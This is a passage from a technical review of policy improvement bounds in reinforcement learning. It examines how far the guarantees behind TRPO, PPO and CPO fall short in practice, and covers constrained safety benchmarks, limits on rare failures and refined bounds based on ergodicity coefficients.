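*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) tried to close this gap theoretically by deriving a bound that penalizes an average divergence and proposing an algorithm that uses samples to maximize the bound itself. It left experiments to a future version. A year later, Achiam and colleagues proved a bound of the same kind, but their algorithm, CPO, uses a trust region because the steps the bound guarantees are too small.

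### What PPO computes

PPO has no constraint on KL divergence. It uses the ratio r, the new policy's probability of each sampled action divided by the old policy's. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) multiplies each estimated advantage by r, and by r clipped to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The objective averages the smaller of the two products. If an action has a positive advantage, raising its ratio beyond 1.2 doesn't increase the objective further. *ExO-PPO* (2026) notes that PPO ignores the penalty in the policy improvement bound and uses this clipping instead.

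The PPO paper correctly calls its clipped objective a lower bound on the surrogate. This is easy to misread as a lower bound on the change in return, but the surrogate can itself overstate that change.

Even if clipping kept every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the TV in a state could still reach 0.1, because it is half the average of |r − 1| under the old policy. At γ = 0.99, that is 20 times the largest average TV at which Corollary 1 can certify anything. Keeping the TV within that limit would require a clipping range of about 0.99 to 1.01.

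The PPO experiments also tested a KL penalty, which is closer to the theorem than clipping is. They covered seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, and scores were scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on the task. Fixed penalty coefficients of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 gave scores between 0.62 and 0.72, and clipping the probability ratio to 0.8–1.2 gave 0.82.

The TRPO theorem's penalty coefficient is 4εγ/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action. PPO's objective is an average per step, so the coefficient has to be multiplied by 1−γ, which gives 396ε at γ = 0.99. PPO implementations commonly rescale the advantages to a standard deviation of 1, which makes ε at least 1. The theorem's coefficient is then at least 396, or 132 times the best-scoring fixed penalty, 3.

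### Errors that the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes exact advantages. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, measured how far practice departs from this assumption. They trained PPO and TRPO on three simulated robots (a humanoid, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper), with γ = 0.99 and 2,048 steps of data per update. At several points in training, they collected far more data from the current policy and compared the algorithm's estimates with estimates from the larger sample.

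They first tested estimates of the gradient, the direction in which the surrogate rises fastest. At each sample size, they computed ten estimates from the same policy and compared them with one another and with a gradient estimated from ten million steps. With about 2,000 steps per estimate, the agreement was poor, and it got worse later in training and on the humanoid. Sometimes the correlation with the better gradient was zero or negative. The agents still improved, so a bad estimate in one update does not prevent progress over many, but that progress does not certify any single update.

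The advantages come from a value network, which predicts the return from each state. On new data from the walker, this network fitted its training targets closely but missed the true values by about 50%. This can happen because the targets are computed partly from the network's earlier predictions, which may be wrong.

On a return of 60, an error of 50% is 30 points. Much of it may cancel, because an advantage is a difference between two returns, but the remaining error must be tiny for a certificate to hold. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound that lowers the guaranteed change by 2e/(1−γ), where e is the largest error in the estimated target for any state and action. At γ = 0.99 that is 200e, so an error of 0.00007 points would wipe out the guaranteed gain of 0.0126 in the example above. The paper states that its method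 cannot guarantee monotonic improvement, because it has no small upper limit on e.

Ilyas and colleagues also compared the surrogate with the true return as they moved the policy along its next update and along a random direction. They estimated the true return at each point from a million steps. Early in training, the surrogate and the return had similar shapes. Later, with the usual amount of data, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the return.

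With several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the return much better, but PPO's steps still consistently lowered the return. For TRPO, much of the mismatch therefore seems to come from sampling error, which the theorem does not account for, and less from the change in visited states, which its penalty covers. These runs used KL limits between 0.04 and 0.13, chosen by a search over settings. At those limits, Proposition 1 allows the return to fall by 2,800ε to 5,000ε.

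### Adding a penalty for limited data

Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to cover the sampling error in the gradient. Their version subtracts a second penalty, σR times the standard deviation of the gain that single samples predict for the step. Here σ describes how heavy the tails of the noise are and is at least 1, and

R² = [d + 2√(d ln(1/p)) + 2 ln(1/p)]/n,

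for a policy with d parameters, n independent samples and a permitted failure probability p.

Their networks had roughly 5,000 parameters and their batches had 1,000 steps. With p = 0.05, R is 2.3. Even without the original penalty, the bound can be positive only if the predicted gain exceeds 2.3 standard deviations of the single-sample predictions. The ordinary standard error for 1,000 samples is only 0.03 standard deviations. The threshold is about 70 times that because the algorithm chooses its direction after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every direction in a 5,000-dimensional space at once. A batch of 50,000 steps lowers R to 0.32.

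Even this bound holds only up to the error in the linear and quadratic approximations. It also assumes independent samples, but a batch of 1,000 steps may come from a single run of the robot, in which each step depends heavily on the one before.

In the experiments, small batches also led TRPO to propose updates that were too large. Before the line search, almost 40% of proposed updates had at least twice the intended KL divergence, and almost 20% had at least three times. With 1,000 steps and 5,000 parameters, the data contain no information about the divergence in many parameter directions, and the algorithm can move too far in them. The line search corrected the excess, but at that batch size TRPO relied heavily on it to enforce a limit that the trust region was supposed to enforce.

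UA-TRPO, an algorithm by Queeney and colleagues, shrinks the step in directions where the gradient is noisy and avoids directions that the data do not cover. The researchers compared it with TRPO on four simulated robots, with 50 runs per task. They set the strength of UA-TRPO's added term so that the average KL divergence between successive policies matched TRPO's, so any difference had to come from the direction of the steps rather than their size. The average result of UA-TRPO's worst 20% of runs was similar to or better than TRPO's on every task. When the researchers added adversarial noise to the gradients, UA-TRPO's average return was 98% higher than TRPO's on one task and 66% higher on another.

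### What keeps the steps small

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) looked for the parts of PPO and TRPO that control the size of an update. They listed nine details in the standard PPO code that papers mention only in passing or not at all, such as rescaling the rewards and, during training, lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the network's weights.

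They first give a mathematical reason to doubt that clipping enforces a limit. When an update begins, the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1, so the first gradient step is the same with or without clipping. A large step can move a ratio far outside the clipping range. If the ratio is outside on the side where clipping applies, that sample contributes nothing to the gradient, so it does not move the ratio back.

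Their measurements on the humanoid agree with this. The largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit of 1.2, both in full PPO and in a version without the extra code details. The average KL divergence nevertheless stayed in line with TRPO's limit of 0.07. It rose throughout training in the version without the code details, but peaked halfway and then fell in full PPO. Since both versions use the same clipping, the code details must account for the difference.

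The team then tested each algorithm with and without the code details, and also tested a version without clipping. Each average return below comes from at least 80 trained agents.

| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with code details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without code details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with code details, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
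| TRPO with code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without code details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Adding the code details raised the return in every comparison, and on each task the largest gain exceeded the largest difference between PPO and TRPO. PPO without clipping did better than PPO without the code details on all three tasks, matched full PPO on the humanoid, and came within 13% of full PPO on the walker.

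This seems to contradict the original PPO experiments, in which the version without clipping or a penalty scored −0.39, worse than a random policy. The settings probably explain the difference. In the original experiments, the other settings stayed the same when clipping was removed. Engstrom and colleagues searched for new settings, and their learning rates for the unclipped version were 5 to 7.5 times lower than those for PPO. The steps have to be kept small somehow, and a low learning rate can do that without clipping.

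Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and proposed a different explanation for PPO's success. On the hopper, standard PPO goes over each batch ten times and repeatedly exceeds its own ratio limit. PPO with a single pass stays within the limit, as does vanilla policy gradient, an older method with no trust region, but both learn worse policies. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the trust region, because ten passes also give the value network ten times as much training. Their main experiment separates the two effects better by changing only the number of training steps for vanilla policy gradient's value network. With more steps, vanilla policy gradient matched or outperformed PPO on the standard robot benchmarks. This fits the 50% errors that Ilyas and colleagues found. It does not show that large policy steps are harmless, since vanilla policy gradient stayed within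 PPO's ratio limit in the hopper test.

Other work gives up conservative updates altogether. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) proves a bound for an unrestricted policy update and compares it with the bound for conservative policy iteration. The unrestricted update can be larger, but its bound, unlike the older one, does not guarantee improvement for a small enough step.

### The theorem as a guide to design

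A defender of TRPO can reply that the theorem was meant to identify what to control, the change in the policy's action probabilities, and that experiments then determined how tightly to control it. On this view, nobody meant the theorem as a certificate. The original paper supports this reading by listing its departures from the theory. Li and colleagues openly adopt the same position after proving that TRPO's radius vanishes at γ = 1. They keep the trust region as a "design guide" and treat its size as a setting to tune. Teaching material has also become careful on this point: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that PPO "does not make the policy update mathematically safe". The defense does not cover papers such as *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, which still present monotonic improvement as guaranteed.

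The defense can be tested as a claim about design, and the results are mixed. The broadest lesson from the theorem, to limit how far each update moves the policy, holds up well. In the PPO experiments, removing only this limit made the algorithm perform very badly. But the lesson is not specific to this theorem. The natural policy gradient, which predates TRPO by more than a decade, already measured steps by KL divergence, and a low learning rate also keeps steps small.

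The theorem recommends penalizing KL divergence, but a fixed limit on it worked better in the TRPO experiments. The limit produced hopping and walking gaits that moved forward, while a fixed penalty did not, even with the best step size from a search. The theorem's penalty coefficient also didn't help in choosing a practical one. When the PPO experiments adjusted the penalty to reach a target KL divergence, targets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave scores of 0.68, 0.74 and 0.71, so performance hardly changed over a tenfold range. All three targets are at least 59 times the certifiable limit for γ = 0.99.

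If the theorem guides the size of the trust region, the best KL limit should shrink roughly with the square of 1−γ, or about 12,000-fold between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.999. The TRPO experiments and those of Ilyas, Engstrom and their colleagues leave this prediction largely untested because they all kept γ at 0.99. Tuning the limit separately at several discount factors would test it directly.

UA-TRPO is the best evidence in defense of the bounds. Queeney and colleagues noticed that an existing bound omitted sampling error, derived the missing term, and used its form to decide which update directions to distrust. The resulting algorithm's worst runs were no worse than TRPO's and sometimes better. The researchers still chose the strength of that term by tuning.

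## Bounds on constraint violation

CPO extends TRPO with a separate limit on cost. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected discounted cost, J_C, is at most d. If there are several kinds of danger, each has its own cost and limit.

The argument that bounds a fall in return also bounds a rise in cost. With costs in place of rewards, Achiam and colleagues obtain

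J_C(new) ≤ J_C(old) + cost surrogate + 2γε_C/(1−γ)² × average TV.

The cost surrogate and ε_C are the earlier surrogate and ε, computed from costs instead of rewards.

CPO chooses the update with the highest return surrogate that meets two conditions. The old cost plus the cost surrogate must be at most d, and the average KL divergence must be at most δ. The first condition lets d replace the first two terms of the bound. By Pinsker's inequality, the second keeps the average TV to at most √(δ/2). Since 2√(δ/2) = √(2δ), the result is CPO's Proposition 2:

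J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε_C/(1−γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier of ε_C is 1,400, as for the return. Suppose the limit is 5 and ε_C is 0.5, so that in the worst state the new policy's actions add half a step of unsafe time on average. The proposition's bound is then 700 on the excess and 705 on the total cost, although the cost cannot exceed 100. The bound excludes something only if ε_C is below 95/1,400, or 0.068. As with the return, the elementary trajectory limit rules out a change of more than 88 points if the TV is at most 0.0707 in every state.

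Real violations can still be large. In the earlier two-state example, if the state with no way out is the unsafe one, the update that CPO's trust region allowed raises the cost from almost 0 to about 13.5, over a limit of 5. A batch with no visits to that state contains no evidence of this risk.

CPO's guarantee on the return also has a gap when the old policy is over its cost limit. Proposition 1 assumes that the old policy is among the candidates, so the chosen update has a surrogate gain of at least zero. But the constraints can exclude an old policy that is over the limit, and CPO may then have to give up return to bring the cost down. The proof does not cover this case, although Achiam and colleagues write that CPO inherits the guarantee.

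### The update that would keep the guarantee

The idealized update that does keep the cost within its limit requires

J_C(old) + cost surrogate + β√KL ≤ d, with β = √2 × γε_C/(1−γ)².

The left side is an upper bound on the new policy's cost, so any update that passes this test also satisfies the real limit. CPO replaces the β term with a fixed trust region because, according to Achiam and colleagues, the guaranteed update "will take too-small steps in practice".

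The constraint bound can guarantee only much smaller steps than CPO usually allows. At γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.5, β is 7,000. If the current cost is 4, the limit is 5, and an update leaves the cost surrogate unchanged, the penalty β√KL can be at most 1. Then √KL can be at most 1/7,000, while CPO's usual limit allows 0.1, a step 700 times as long. This overstates the gap, because ε_C shrinks along with the step. If ε_C is 0.5 at a KL divergence of 0.01 and falls in proportion to √KL, the guaranteed step is about 26 times shorter than CPO's.

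The guaranteed update becomes more restrictive once the policy reaches its cost limit, because it then allows only changes predicted to reduce cost by more than the penalty. Reward and safety often conflict in these tasks, so the best policy will usually be at the limit, and the guaranteed update would approach it very slowly.

The guarantee left after this trade is Proposition 2, which is much weaker than the paper's description of CPO as a method that "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training". The abstract uses the weaker phrase "near-constraint satisfaction".

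### What CPO did in its own experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on five combinations of robot and task. In the Circle tasks, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow safe strip. In the Gather tasks, it collects apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches, with eight bombs in total. They used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which raises the multiplier of ε_C to 5,629. The last two columns below are calculated from these settings.

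| Task | Steps per episode | Cost limit | Largest possible cost | ε_C must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 | 56 | 0.0090 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 184 | 0.031 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 199 | 0.034 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.0014 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.0014 |

In the Gather tasks, the bound becomes vacuous if, in any single state, the update moves 0.14% of the probability from avoiding a bomb to touching one.

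Part of the problem is that the formula uses an effective horizon of 200 steps even for episodes of 15. A version for episodes of T steps is easy to derive. If the TV is at most α in every state, the distribution of states at step t can drift by at most tα. Each step then adds at most 2tαε_C to the error, and adding these up from t = 0 to T−1 gives

excess cost ≤ αε_C × T(T−1).

With α = 0.0707 and T = 15, this is 14.9ε_C, so the bound rules out some otherwise possible constraint violations in Point-Gather whenever ε_C is below 0.53. Such values of ε_C are realistic, but the derivation requires a limit on the total variation distance in every state, and CPO limits only an average over states.

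The measured costs were far lower than Proposition 2 allows. The paper plots them as averages over five runs in the Point tasks and ten in the others. CPO held the average cost almost exactly at the limit in the two Point tasks and enforced the limit approximately in the other three. TRPO, which ignores costs, exceeded the limit in every task. A third method, primal-dual optimization, adjusts a penalty on cost during training. It usually ended up within the limit but exceeded it along the way, with a spike in Ant-Circle when the robot learned to run.

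Some of CPO's success came from a safety margin that is not in the theorem. In four of the five tasks, the researchers added to each step's cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within 5 or 20 steps. CPO constrained this inflated cost, and the main curves show it too. In a separate comparison, CPO nearly met the true limit without the margin and did better with it. The researchers also had to tune how the algorithm estimates cost advantages. On the more complex robots, one setting made CPO overestimate the cost gradient and take unsafe steps.

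### Safety Gym and later benchmarks

That comparison covered only five tasks, and the inventors of the algorithm had designed it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe exploration. It also introduced a common set of simulated tasks, Safety Gym, and compared several constrained algorithms on it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes the aim as agents that respect safety constraints during training, which is the subject of Proposition 2. The new tasks exposed limits of CPO, and Achiam later developed constrained methods in a different direction.

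Researchers now mostly use a maintained successor, Safety Gymnasium. Its usual limit is a total cost of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this limit on ten tasks in which each step costs either 0 or 1, so the agent is allowed to be unsafe in up to 2.5% of steps. *SGPC* (2026) starts from the same limit on eight tasks and then tightens it to 15 and 5.

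CPO still appears in these comparisons as a baseline. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs it on eight tasks with the limit of 25, together with a newer trust-region method, C-TRPO. The paper checks whether each trained policy meets the limit, rather than relying on the method's theorem, and compares rewards only among those that do. *SB-TRPO* (2025), another trust-region method, aims for zero cost on the hardest versions of the navigation tasks. Its results table reports the best reward among methods with a safety probability of at least 50%, a threshold that shows the field is still far from reliable zero-cost behavior on these tasks.

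The benchmarks also weight all 1,000 steps equally when summing cost, while Proposition 2 discounts later steps. An agent could incur no cost for 500 steps and then a cost of 1 on each of the next 500. With γ = 0.99, its discounted cost would be 0.65, well below a limit of 5, but its benchmark cost would be 500, twenty times the limit of 25. Even a tight bound on discounted cost would therefore be of little use in judging whether an agent meets the benchmark's constraint.

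Removing the discount makes the bound looser. For episodes of fixed length, the formula gives a maximum excess of 70,600ε_C at T = 1,000 and α = 0.0707. The largest possible excess over the limit of 25 is 975, so the bound is informative only if ε_C is below about 0.014.

### Limiting the chance of a high cost

A limit on expected cost does not distinguish between policies that distribute the same expected cost very differently across runs. Suppose one policy spends 5% of every run in unsafe states, while another is safe throughout 95% of runs and unsafe throughout the other 5%. Both have an expected cost of 5 on the scale from 0 to 100.

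Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a level ℓ. Their algorithm, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality. For a cost with mean μ below ℓ and standard deviation σ,

P(cost > ℓ) ≤ σ²/[σ² + (ℓ−μ)²].

The inequality holds for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. To guarantee a probability of at most 2%, the mean has to be at least seven standard deviations below ℓ, because 1/(1 + 7²) = 0.02. For a normal distribution, about two would be enough.

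This caution makes the constraint easier to estimate. The direct approach scores a run 1 if its cost exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise, then limits the average score to 0.02. Only runs above ℓ raise that average, and a batch of 1,000 runs with a true rate of 0.1% would contain about one. Canary instead estimates the mean and variance of the cost, to which every run with a nonzero cost contributes. This advantage disappears if nearly all runs have zero cost.

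Tangri and Calliess gave CPO the direct version of the constraint and compared it with Canary on three tasks, with 30 runs each. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has a limited battery, and the cost is the energy it uses. In PointGoal, the agent must reach a target while avoiding hazards. IcyLake is a grid of 16 squares, some icy. The results are averages over the second half of training, and the permitted probability was 2% throughout.

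| | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost level ℓ | 150 | 100 | 5.5 |
| Probability of exceeding ℓ, CPO | 3.0% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| Probability of exceeding ℓ, Canary | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Training runs within 2%, CPO | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Training runs within 2%, Canary | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| Reward, CPO | 203 | 12.1 | 0.96 |
| Reward, Canary | 81 | 4.0 | 0.67 |

CPO exceeded its limit by a factor of 1.5 to 3. That is still a large reduction from PPO, which had no constraint and exceeded ℓ in 31% to 69% of runs. Canary met the limit on average in all three tasks but earned much less reward.

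Canary's good results are not a certificate either. The typical mean cost was 6.1 standard deviations below ℓ in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, short of the required seven. With those values, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the probability of exceeding ℓ is below 2.6% in EcoAnt and 3.8% in PointGoal. The measured probabilities were lower because the actual cost distributions were less extreme than the worst case. The distributions were still far from normal, and a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have underestimated the probability by a factor of 2 million in EcoAnt and 30,000 in PointGoal.

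Canary's guarantee for a single update is an extension of CPO's and has the same weakness. It bounds

B = 49σ² − (ℓ−μ)²,

which must be at most zero for a 2% limit. One term of the permitted excess is K × 2ε_C/0.02 × [μ + ε_C/(1−γ)], where K is CPO's multiplier, √(2δ)γ/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.5, this term alone is at least 1,400 × 50 × 50 = 3.5 million. If costs lie between 0 and 100, the variance is at most 2,500 and B can never exceed 122,500.

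Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that their bound loosens without limit as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks. They also do not account for errors in the estimated advantages and costs. In their experiments they do not discount costs, so γ is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

### How fast a rare failure can become common

For a catastrophe, the quantity of interest is usually the probability that it happens at all. KL divergence limits how fast this probability can change, through a result called the data-processing inequality. If we reduce each trajectory to a single fact, such as whether it contained a failure, the KL divergence between the two policies cannot increase. Let p be the old policy's failure rate per episode and q the new one's. Then

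q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln[(1−q)/(1−p)] ≤ KL(new‖old),

where the right side compares the distributions of whole trajectories.

Suppose the old policy fails once in a million episodes and the trajectory KL divergence is 0.01. At q = 0.00157 the left side is about 0.01, so the failure rate may rise to about 0.0016, nearly 1,600 times the old rate. This limit is much tighter than the 0.07 that Pinsker's inequality would allow. It cannot be improved, because if the episode contains one dangerous decision and the update changes only that decision, raising the failure rate to 0.00157 produces a divergence of 0.01.

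A second update of the same size could raise the rate to about 1%, and a third to 2.7%.

Trust-region algorithms allow much more than this because they limit the average divergence per step, and the divergence between whole trajectories is the sum over all steps. At 0.01 per step, the total for an episode of 1,000 steps is 10. The left side then reaches its limit at q = 0.763, where it is 10.34 − 0.34 = 10.00, so a failure rate of one in a million could rise to 76% in a single update.

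A trust region on the average KL divergence permits this extreme. For example, a chemical plant controller might reach a critical valve once per episode, at step 500. The old policy opens the valve by mistake with probability 0.000001, and the new one does so with probability 0.76. The policies are identical at every other step. The KL divergence is 10 at the valve and 0 elsewhere, so the average over 1,000 steps is 0.01.

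As in the two-state example, the sampled data would almost certainly contain no sign of the danger. The humanoid batches in the CPO experiments held 50 episodes, and the chance that the old policy fails even once in 50 episodes is about 1 in 20,000.

Limiting the divergence in every state would help, though not enough. With a limit of 0.01 at the valve, the failure rate could reach only 0.0016. But the agent might instead be able to make a fatal mistake at any of the 1,000 steps. If the old policy made one with probability 10⁻⁹ per step, the limit would let that probability rise to 0.0008, giving a 55% chance of failure per episode.

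TRPO limits KL(old‖new). With a total divergence of 0.01 in this direction, the new policy's failure rate can be as high as about 1%, even if the old policy never fails.

Guaranteeing that the failure rate at most doubles, from one to two in a million, requires a trajectory divergence below 3.9 × 10⁻⁷. Spread over 1,000 steps, that is about 26 million times smaller than the usual limit. Proposition 2 doesn't give a useful bound either. If a failure has a cost of 1 and the update raises its probability at the valve to 0.0016, ε_C is about 0.0016. With γ = 0.99, the proposition then allows up to 2.2 additional failures per episode, although an episode can have at most one. A useful guarantee against rare failures has to come from something else, such as knowledge of the environment or a very large number of tests.

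### Guarantees when the states can be counted

If an environment has only a few states and actions, an algorithm can estimate what happens after each action in each state and track how uncertain those estimates are. This allows much stronger guarantees without a trust region.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm, OptPess-LP, that keeps every policy it runs within the cost limit, with a probability chosen in advance. It must start with a policy known to be safe. After each episode, it updates its estimates and adds a margin to every estimated cost, with larger margins for actions it has rarely tried. It then runs the most promising policy whose cost is within the limit even with the margins included. Until the safe policy's own cost with margins is low enough, it runs only that policy.

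The paper gives the length of this first phase only up to unstated constants, but we can calculate a best case from the algorithm's definition. Let S be the number of states, H the number of steps per episode, τ the cost limit and c₀ the safe policy's cost. The margin for an action that the algorithm has tried N times at a given step is

(1 + HS) × √(Z/N),

where Z is a logarithm that depends on the size of the problem and the permitted failure probability. The first phase ends when the safe policy's padded cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and τ. Suppose the estimates are already exact and the safe policy always follows the same path, so that N is simply the number of episodes. The margins over H steps then have to add up to less than (τ−c₀)/2, which requires

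N > Z × [2H(1 + HS)/(τ−c₀)]².

Take 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode. Let the cost limit be 2 out of a possible 10, and let the safe policy have a cost of 1. For a failure probability of 5% over a planned 10 billion episodes, Z is 37.1. The requirement is then

37.1 × (20 × 101)² ≈ 151 million episodes.

Until then, the algorithm may run only the policy it started with. If the safe policy visits all ten states equally often at each step, the requirement rises to 1.5 billion. Unlike CPO's guarantee, this one is non-vacuous from the first episode, but improvement can begin only after a very long time.

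The same paper has a second algorithm for cases in which a safe policy exists but is unknown. Its total violation is guaranteed to stay below a constant, however long training continues, although episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it in this total. The algorithm tightens the cost limit by an amount that shrinks as it gains experience, and the analysis allows arbitrary behavior until this amount falls below (τ−c₀)/2. In the example above, that takes about 168 billion episodes. Each of them can exceed the limit by up to 8, so the bound includes a term of 1.3 trillion, which is more than the largest possible total violation in any shorter training run.

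The algorithm in a later paper, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026), needs far fewer episodes, but its guarantee covers only the policy it returns at the end. Let A be the number of actions, e the permitted shortfall in return, and ζ the gap between the cost limit and the lowest achievable cost. The number of episodes grows as SAH³/e² if the final policy may also exceed the cost limit by e, and as SAH⁵/(e²ζ²) if it may not exceed the limit at all.

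For the same small example, with e = 0.5 and ζ = 1, these expressions give 160,000 and 16 million. The true requirements are larger because the expressions omit logarithms and constants. The algorithm's uncertainty terms alone contain constants of about 51 and 60.

The final policy is an equal mixture of all the policies that the algorithm ran during training. Its expected cost is the average of their expected costs, so it can be within the limit even if many of those policies exceeded it. This is acceptable when training takes place in a simulator, but it would not protect a physical robot while it learns.

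None of these algorithms applies directly to the tasks people use CPO for. Splitting each of the humanoid's 102 state variables into just two ranges gives about 5 × 10³⁰ states, and the best-case wait for OptPess-LP grows with the square of the number of states.

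## Tighter bounds from the structure of the environment

The penalties in the bounds behind TRPO and CPO contain two factors of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). One converts a per-step average into a return and cannot be removed. The other comes from the worst-case assumption that the agent never recovers from a changed action.

In *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, Dai and Gluzman replace the factor that comes from this assumption with a measure of how quickly the influence of the starting state fades.

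### From discounting to restarts

The proof first builds discounting into a modified environment, where at each step the agent moves normally with probability γ and otherwise jumps back to a starting state. The long-run share of time the agent spends in each state then equals the discounted distribution of visits, d_old or d_new. The proof can therefore use existing results on how far such long-run shares can move when the transition probabilities change.

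One of those results uses the ergodicity coefficient, τ₁. Let N(s, z) be the expected discounted number of visits to state z when the new policy starts in state s. For γ below 1, the paper's definition is equivalent to

τ₁ = ½ × Σ |N(s, z) − N(s′, z)|, summed over z, for the pair s, s′ that makes it largest.

If runs from two different states never reach a common state, τ₁ equals the effective horizon, which is 100 at γ = 0.99. If the next state doesn't depend on the current one, the two runs differ only in their first state, and τ₁ is 1.

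A changed action may send the agent to a different next state, and from there it follows the new policy from a different place. Since τ₁ limits how much that can matter in total,

TV(d_new, d_old) ≤ γτ₁ × average TV.

Putting this into the proof of CPO's Corollary 1 gives Dai and Gluzman's Theorem 1, written here on the 0-to-100 scale:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ surrogate − 2γετ₁/(1−γ) × average TV.

The best-case condition for certifying an improvement also changes, from an average TV below (1−γ)/(2γ) to one below 1/(2γτ₁). At TRPO's usual KL limit of 0.01, where the TV can be 0.0707, certification becomes possible if τ₁ is below about 7.

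The new bound also stays finite as γ approaches 1. The visit counts N(s, z) grow without limit, but in an environment where the effect of the starting state fades, the differences between the counts stay finite, and so does τ₁. In the limit, the new bound becomes a bound on the average reward per step.

Dai and Gluzman prove that τ₁ is the smallest coefficient that bounds the drift for every possible old chain of states, if we know only how the new policy moves between states. The whole bound can still be loose, because the proof multiplies the drift by the largest |Ā(s)| and assumes that two different actions lead to entirely different next states. Two slightly different torques usually lead to almost the same next state.

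### When forgetting helps

In the earlier two-state example, the new policy leaves the good state with probability 0.00995 per step and can never return. Starting in the good state, it makes 50.4 discounted visits there and 49.6 to the bad state. Starting in the bad state, it makes 0 and 100. Half the total difference gives τ₁ = 50.4, and the penalty is

2 × 0.99 × 0.985 × 100 × 50.4 × 0.00995 = 97.8,

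compared with 194.1 before. The drift limit is now exact, yet the bound still allows a fall of 196 points on a scale of 100. A state with no way out is never forgotten.

The result is very different if the agent can recover. Suppose the old policy leaves the good state with probability 0.02 per step and returns from the bad one with probability 0.1. An update lowers these probabilities to 0.01 and 0.09, so it helps in the good state but hurts in the bad one. With two states, τ₁ is 1/(1−γ(1−p−q)), where p and q are the new policy's probabilities of leaving and returning. For γ = 0.99, τ₁ is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.90) = 9.17.

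Under the old policy, being in the good state is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.88) = 7.76 points more than being in the bad one. Moving 1% of the probability therefore changes the average advantage by 0.01 × 0.99 × 7.76 = 0.0769, upwards in the good state and downwards in the bad one. The old policy spends 84.6% of its discounted time in the good state, so

surrogate = 100 × 0.0769 × (0.846 − 0.154) = 5.3

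CPO penalty = 2 × 0.99 × 0.0769 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 15.2

penalty with τ₁ = 2 × 0.99 × 0.0769 × 100 × 9.17 × 0.01 = 1.4.

CPO's bound allows a loss of up to 9.9 points, while the refined bound guarantees a gain of at least 3.9. The true gain is 6.3. So a policy improvement bound can be informative at γ = 0.99 for an update that changes 1% of the action probabilities, if we know τ₁.

### Where the coefficient would come from

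The coefficient in the theorem describes the new policy, which nobody has run yet. Substituting the old policy's coefficient can produce a false guarantee. Suppose the old policy never leaves the good state but would return from the bad one with probability 0.1, which gives it a τ₁ of 9.17. An update raises the probability of leaving the good state to 0.00995 and lowers the probability of returning to 0. The average TV is only 0.00995, because the old policy never visits the bad state. The surrogate is −9.0 and ε is 0.908, so the bound on the fall is 25 points with the old policy's coefficient. The real fall is 49.6 points. With the new policy's coefficient, 50.4, the bound is 99 points.

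Swapping the two policies in the proof makes it valid to use the old policy's coefficient. The drift limit is then γ × τ₁(old) × average TV, but this average is over the states that the *new* policy visits. A limit on the TV in every state would bound this average, but TRPO and CPO don't enforce one.

Even for a known policy, τ₁ is a maximum over pairs of states, which sampling cannot settle in a large environment. Dai and Gluzman offer two upper limits. One is

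τ₁ ≤ (n−1)/(1−γ|λ₂|),

where n is the number of states and |λ₂|, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the slowest differences between starting states fade. At γ = 0.99 and |λ₂| = 0.9, this limit is below the 100 it is meant to improve on only if the environment has at most 11 states. Even with |λ₂| = 0, it has to have 100 or fewer.

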